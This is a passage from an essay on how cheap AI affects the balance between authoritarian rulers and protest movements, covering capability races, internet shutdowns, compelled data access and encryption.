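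Success at translation, legal advice and counting pledges depends on a model's absolute capability, not on whether it is better than an opponent's. The same is true when a government reads ordinary messages from people who aren't hiding anything, because once a model can understand those messages, a more capable one would add little. Cheap AI therefore helps challengers organize and also helps rulers watch people who take no precautions.

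Relative capability matters more when each side tries to defeat the other's efforts, as in breaking into phones, disguising a fake account or inventing slang that the censors won't recognize. The ruler's larger budget helps in these contests, and so does a lead of a few months in AI, because a new model may find a flaw in a phone before anyone has fixed it. Persuasion also depends partly on relative capability, because both sides compete for the same people's attention.

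A ruler can also take the challengers' tools away. If he cuts off the internet, as Iran did in January 2026, people can still use models on their own computers, but not the best ones. DeepSeek V4-Flash has 284 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Even at four bits each, they would take up 142 gigabytes of memory, more than almost any laptop has. A model a tenth of that size would fit on a good laptop, but its owner couldn't send anyone a leaflet it had translated. The government, meanwhile, could keep its own servers and network running.

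Rulers can also order companies to hand over data. A bank, phone company or messaging service may have spent years and a great deal of money collecting records on millions of people. A movement cannot demand the police's records in the same way. This power may be the ruler's largest advantage of scale, because he gets the different kinds of data that are most useful together without having to collect them.

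Encryption limits what the ruler can get, since a company can't hand over messages it can't read. The company may still know who contacted whom and when, which is enough to identify a dissident's friends. A foreign company with no staff or property in the country can refuse the ruler's demands, and the ruler can then block its service. But blocking popular services can be dangerous for the ruler. Nepal's prime minister resigned in September 2025 after his government's block on social media platforms helped set off mass protests.
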